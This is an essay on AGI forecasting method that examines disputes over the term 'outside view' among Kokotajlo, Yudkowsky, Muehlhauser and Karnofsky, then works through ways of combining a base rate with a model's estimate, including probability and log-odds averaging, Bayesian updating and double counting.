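Kokotajlo listed everything he could remember people calling an outside view. The list includes reference class forecasting, which he thinks is roughly what the term originally meant. But people also used the term for extending a trend, deferring to a large group such as surveyed experts, and distrusting ideas that sound weird. Some used it for correcting for a bias or averaging several methods, and others for a prior, which might be based only on intuition.

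His list of inside views is just as mixed, including detailed causal models, subject expertise and intuitions from closely imagining a scenario. Deferring to many people counts as an outside view, but deferring to a trusted few counts as an inside view. Extending a trend starts as an outside view and becomes an inside view when someone argues that it is the right trend to extend. Cotra's biological anchors model is on both lists.

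Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. He based this on a "fuzzy memory" of hundreds of conversations, and two readers replied that they had rarely seen the term misused, so the figure is weak evidence. But he had also caught himself misusing it, two years after writing a long summary of the research on superforecasting.

Kokotajlo's main charge is that other methods called "outside view" benefit from the good reputation of reference classes. That reputation comes from experiments and tournaments in which people compared a case with similar past cases. Those studies didn't test whether people should distrust weird ideas, or how much they should adjust a forecast date to allow for bias. For example, someone might double her estimate of the wait for AGI because she thinks AI researchers tend to favour short timelines. She has chosen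 the factor of two by intuition and hasn't considered biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo accepts that such a correction may be reasonable, but he objects to calling it an outside view because that makes it sound better tested than it is.

Kokotajlo also rejects an argument he had heard, that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff (the rise from the first AGI to much more powerful AI) must rely on outside views because nobody has ever seen one. He calls this "exactly backwards", because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs for forecasters to count.

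One reader defended the original remark, arguing that without any past takeoffs, forecasters also lack a tested model of one, and may have even fewer good models than passable reference classes. Kokotajlo replied that models often work in completely new situations, such as the first Moon landing. But its engineers had well-tested laws of motion and could check their designs on earlier flights, while nobody has a theory of intelligence that is nearly as reliable. The lack of precedents therefore weakens the outside view, but it doesn't make the available inside views good.

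### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "on the outside view, AGI is decades away" can mean at least four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| What the speaker may mean | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Projects like AGI usually take decades longer | Durations of comparable projects, including those that failed or are still running |
| A measured trend will not reach the level of AGI for decades | The measurements, evidence of what level amounts to AGI, and a record of how long similar trends have lasted |
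| Most people qualified to judge expect AGI decades from now | A survey with a clear definition, the respondents' past accuracy, and how independently they formed their views |
| AGI soon sounds too strange to be true | A count of how often equally strange claims came true by the stated date |

Kokotajlo gives Davidson, who uses four reference classes, as an example of someone who does have data for the first claim. The fourth claim is the hardest to support because people remember strange claims selectively, with sceptics recalling failed prophecies and enthusiasts recalling flying machines.

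The four claims can also conflict. If METR's time horizons keep growing at the rates it has measured, they reach Lifland and Jurkovic's thresholds for a superhuman coder between 2027 and about 2032. The expert panel surveyed in 2026 gave a median of 2050 for AGI, provided it arrives this century. Both the trend and the survey are on Kokotajlo's list of outside views, so a speaker could use the term for either. (The milestones differ too, which the term also hides.)

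Yudkowsky doubted that changing the vocabulary would help. He predicted that people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting", because they could still pick a class that gave the answer they wanted. He repeated his 2010 rule that the new case must be as similar to the old cases as the old cases are to one another, and called anything looser an analogy. Kokotajlo added analogy to his list, but replied that "reference class forecasting" would still be a better term because it prompts people to ask which class the speaker is using and why.

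Another reader thought Yudkowsky had drawn the line too sharply. Even someone predicting how late she will finish this year's Christmas shopping must decide whether to count the past ten years or her whole adult life. That is a judgment about similarity, though a much easier one than any about AGI.

### Objections to the ban

One reviewer called Kokotajlo's proposal too absolute. The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", but the concepts are still worth having. On LessWrong, to "taboo" a word means to avoid it for a while to see what it stands for, so it shouldn't mean a permanent ban. The reviewer would only ask speakers to consider a more specific phrase, and listeners to ask speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo thought this milder version was very sensible but stood by his own. The reviewer also remembered the slogan "taboo outside view" making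 conversations worse. Kokotajlo replied that some people had reported finding it helpful.

A second reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's series of growth modes an outside view had made the reasoning sound stronger than it was, but kept using both terms. To this reviewer, the two lists seemed to reflect a real difference between outside views, which use patterns as evidence, and inside views, which make specific causal claims based on mechanisms. The reviewer added that neither kind of reasoning is better in general and that an argument's category is weak evidence of its quality.

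This seems right, but it defends the distinction without answering Kokotajlo's complaint. Knowing that an argument relies on patterns helps a listener see what sort of objection would count against it, but not how much to believe it, which is what people who invoke the outside view usually want to show.

In an exchange with Kokotajlo, another defender of the term called the ban "a linguistic solution to a methodological disagreement". He thought that if people trust outside views too much, critics should say so directly. He defined an outside view as reasoning from statistics or reference classes, and argued that most of Kokotajlo's list fits this definition. For example, deferring to experts relies on how often experts are right, and someone who ignores a flyer about a secret quantum cure for cancer may be relying on how often weird claims on flyers are false.

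The defender also described a case in which he thought people had neglected an outside view. Some had argued that AI reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers matched the computing power of an insect's brain, so AI should reach human intelligence when computers match a human brain. But Nick Bostrom had already dated insect-level AI to the 1970s, Moravec had called the best machines of his own day insect-like, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had built a research programme on a similar comparison in the 1990s. Since clever people had been comparing their machines to insects for decades, the latest comparison was weak evidence.

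Another commenter replied that Bostrom had probably used "insect-level" to mean little more than "pretty dumb", and that someone had since compared AI systems with bees much more carefully. The defender agreed that such careful work made the older examples less relevant. They had to look at how each person had reached their claim to decide whether the new one belonged with the old ones. The defender also admitted that the terms "inside view" and "outside view" were convenient here but far from necessary, since he or she could have said "earlier claims of insect-level AI" instead.

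### The case for combining views

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, recommended using several reference classes because any single one may be bad. The forecaster weights each class by how relevant it seems, combines them, and then adjusts the result with an inside view if she knows enough about the case. Muehlhauser also proposed a smaller change of language than Kokotajlo did. He wanted people to say "an outside view" because "the outside view" favours one class and tends to end the conversation.

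To illustrate the method, Muehlhauser imagines choosing a restaurant in San Francisco. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and his usual liking for Asian food all point to a Thai restaurant. Then someone gives him a fruit containing a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. He now doesn't expect to enjoy the meal much, regardless of the reviews.

He doesn't average in the last step, because he knows how the fruit works and can see that his past cases no longer apply. It would be silly to give this knowledge only 20 percent of the weight. Yudkowsky's argument about very fast AI engineers has the same form, but nobody has tested such engineers the way people have tested the fruit.

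Muehlhauser's other example is a form of Moore's law. For decades chips had become faster at carrying out one step after another, but that trend broke in 2004 because engineers could not reduce energy use quickly enough. Muehlhauser presents this as a success for the inside view. When a reader asked whether anyone had predicted it, a researcher working for him investigated. Industry reports had identified the obstacles well in advance and were quite accurate about when they would become serious. The researcher found warnings that progress might stall, but nobody who had predicted that it would. Reports from 2001 to 2005 even gave figures for future chip speeds that proved much too high, though the industry described them as targets.

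So the people who best understood the mechanism warned that the trend might break but made no firm forecast. Someone who combined that warning with the long record of faster chips would have given a break a substantial probability, and probably no one could have justified a stronger claim at the time.

Karnofsky had a more general reason to combine perspectives. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which he wrote for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, contrasts two ways to make a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model from a chain of best guesses and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives and gives more weight to those whose conclusions would probably not change with more information. She "sandboxes" the uncertain ones, limiting their influence however extreme their conclusions.

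Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar. She halves the vaccine charity's figure twice to allow for errors. She has more doubts about the space charity, so she cuts its figure by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent in turn, which leaves 1/8,000 of the original. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which it easily could be if the estimate counts everyone who might one day live in space. A cluster thinker would choose the vaccine charity, because most of the reasons that a cluster thinker trusts favour it.

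Karnofsky argues that one missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long chain of reasoning, and that successful forecasting systems combine models without letting any one dominate. He also expects that correcting such errors will usually bring a conclusion closer to what seems normal. Cotra's forecast is a counterexample if the views of 2026 are right, because correcting her estimate of algorithmic progress brought AGI closer and so moved her conclusion further from what seems normal.

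His argument gives only limited support to averaging timelines. He claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not more accurate beliefs, and says a person can use it to choose the vaccines without deciding how likely space colonisation is. He also denies that it turns uncertain probabilities into low ones. A government could use cluster thinking to choose preparations that make sense under several views of AI, but this would not give it a probability of AGI by 2040, or a reason to think that averaging those views would produce the right one.

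Kokotajlo says Tetlock's work doesn't support the usual recipe either. In his summary, superforecasters break a question into parts, look for reference classes for the parts, and adjust cautiously for the details. They then look for other perspectives, repeat the process and combine the results. A reader objected that this sounds a lot like mixing the two views. Kokotajlo answered that Tetlock tells everyone to make the adjustments, whereas the usual recipe reserves the inside view for people who consider themselves experts. Tetlock's forecasters also start from a base rate and adjust it, rather than averaging two finished forecasts.

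In another exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a forecaster who had published his own timelines saw nothing wrong with holding an unusual inside view while giving the outside view 80 percent of the weight. A commenter was puzzled that he seemed to defer to others about when AGI would arrive but not about whether it would transform the world. The forecaster explained that his answer about transformation was only an input to his inside view, and that he brought in outside views later.

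The commenter also criticized how he had chosen those views, because giving 10 percent to "short timelines people" and 10 percent to "long timelines people" includes whatever opinions happen to be around. The commenter would have preferred him to name two well-informed people who reason differently and explain why he couldn't tell which was better. This is a good suggestion because it replaces a weight on a kind of reasoning with a judgment about particular people, which others can dispute.

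### 5 percent from outside, 60 percent from inside

Suppose that a forecaster wants the probability of AGI by some date. Her reference class gives 5 percent and her model of AI progress gives 60 percent. She can average the probabilities themselves, or she can average their log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 5 percent is odds of 1/19 and 60 percent is odds of 3/2. If w is the weight on the outside view, averaging the logarithms gives combined odds of

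(1/19)ʷ × (3/2)¹⁻ʷ

With w at one half, the odds are 0.28, which is a probability of 22 percent.

| Method | Equal weights | 80% on the outside view |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 33% | 16% |
| Average the log odds | 22% | 9% |

She could also treat the 5 percent as a prior and update it. If what she knows about AI is ten times as likely when AGI is coming by that date as when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the odds rise from 1/19 to 10/19, a probability of about 34 percent. The same two views can therefore yield anything from 9 to 34 percent depending on how she combines them, and many forecasters never mention which method they chose.

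Averaging the probabilities makes sense if exactly one of the two views is right and each weight is the chance that its view is the right one. The weights should then change as results come in. Suppose the outside view gave some new AI result a 10 percent chance, the model gave it 40 percent, and it happened. Multiplying the starting weights of 80 and 20 by those chances makes them equal, since 80 × 10 = 20 × 40. The forecast rises from 16 to 33 percent, even if each view's probability of AGI stays the same. Weights that stay at 80 and 20 whatever happens can't be the chances that each view is right.

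The assumption that only one view is right may also be false. A reference class could correctly predict how often projects meet unexpected delays while a model correctly predicts how fast computing power will grow. A comment on *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes a 2011 paper by Monteith and colleagues on this problem in statistics. The standard Bayesian method of averaging models assumes that one of them is correct, and in tests it tended to do worse than cruder ways of combining them. It did better than the cruder methods when Monteith and colleagues changed it to consider mixtures of models. A statistician can learn which mixtures work from cases with known answers, but there are no such cases for AGI.

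Averaging log odds gives extreme probabilities much more influence than averaging probabilities does. If the outside view were 0.5 percent instead of 5, the equal-weight average of the probabilities would fall only from 33 to 30 percent, but the average of the log odds would fall from 22 to 8 percent. This is appropriate if the forecaster has good evidence that the base rate is so low. But base rates for AGI are seldom reliable enough to distinguish 5 percent from 0.5 percent, so the lower average would mostly reflect error in her guess at the base rate.

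Averaging probabilities is closer to Karnofsky's sandboxing than averaging log odds is. With a weight of 20 percent, the inside view can never add more than 20 percentage points to the forecast, however high its probability. Averaging log odds has no such limit, so a model that gave AGI a probability of 99.9999 percent would pull the forecast up to 60 percent, even with 80 percent of the weight on the outside view. Few people would want a model to have more influence because it is overconfident.

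Neither kind of average can fall outside the range of the two forecasts. Both methods therefore assume that the two views don't contain separate evidence for the same conclusion. If two forecasters have each raised their estimate to 30 percent because of independent studies, they should go higher once they share their evidence, but any average leaves them at 30.

Updating avoids this problem. The forecaster estimates a likelihood ratio, which also takes judgment, but she doesn't have to choose a weight for the inside view as a whole. If she distrusts her reading of the evidence, she can lower the ratio from 10 to 5, for example, which gives 21 percent. She can also take one piece of evidence at a time, such as a benchmark score, and ask how surprising it would be if AGI were still far off. Other people can challenge her answer more easily than a general feeling that the inside view deserves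 20 percent of the weight.

### Counting the same evidence twice

To update correctly, the forecaster has to know where her model's 60 percent came from. A model yields a probability only if it starts from some prior, even an unstated one. The table shows three priors that could lie behind the same 60 percent, how strong the evidence must have been in each case, and the probability she gets by applying that evidence to a 5 percent base rate instead.

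| Prior behind the model's 60% | Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Result from a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 7% |
| 13% | 10 | 34% |
| 5% | 28.5 | 60% |

In the bottom row, the model already includes the base rate, so averaging its 60 percent with the 5 percent counts the base rate twice and wrongly lowers the forecast to 33 percent (or 22). In the top row, the model contains almost no evidence about AGI, and most of its 60 percent comes from the even odds it started with, so an equal-weight average is much too high. A forecaster who hasn't noted her model's starting odds can't tell which row she is in, and neither can her readers.

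Double counting can also make a forecast too high. Suppose she updates by a likelihood ratio of 10 on a study of AI progress, then by another factor of 10 because a panel of experts has shortened its timelines. If the experts were reacting to the same study, her forecast should stay at 34 percent, but the second update raises it to 84 percent. The labels "inside" and "outside" make this mistake easier, since a survey of opinion sounds like a different kind of evidence from a benchmark. The forecaster with the 80 percent weight had a sensible defence. If he had already moved his inputs towards other people's opinions, deferring again at the end would have counted those opinions twice.

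A forecaster who has avoided double counting may still doubt her own judgment, and could reasonably want to move her 60 percent towards a more ordinary figure. *Gears Level & Policy Level*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a better way to decide how far to move it. It argues that the outside view is most useful for correcting an inside view. For example, someone with a deadline should compare when she usually finishes with when she usually expects to finish. If she usually expects to finish ten days early but finishes only one day early, she can move her planned finish nine days later. Her past errors determine the size of the correction, so she doesn't need to choose a weight by intuition.

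For AGI, this would require a record of predicted and actual dates from earlier forecasts by the same person or model. She could build one from shorter-term predictions about AI. If her last twenty milestones had each arrived in about two-thirds of the time she expected, she would have a reason to shorten her next forecast by a third. To apply the same correction to AGI, she would have to assume that its arrival is similar enough to those twenty milestones, which is again a choice of reference class.
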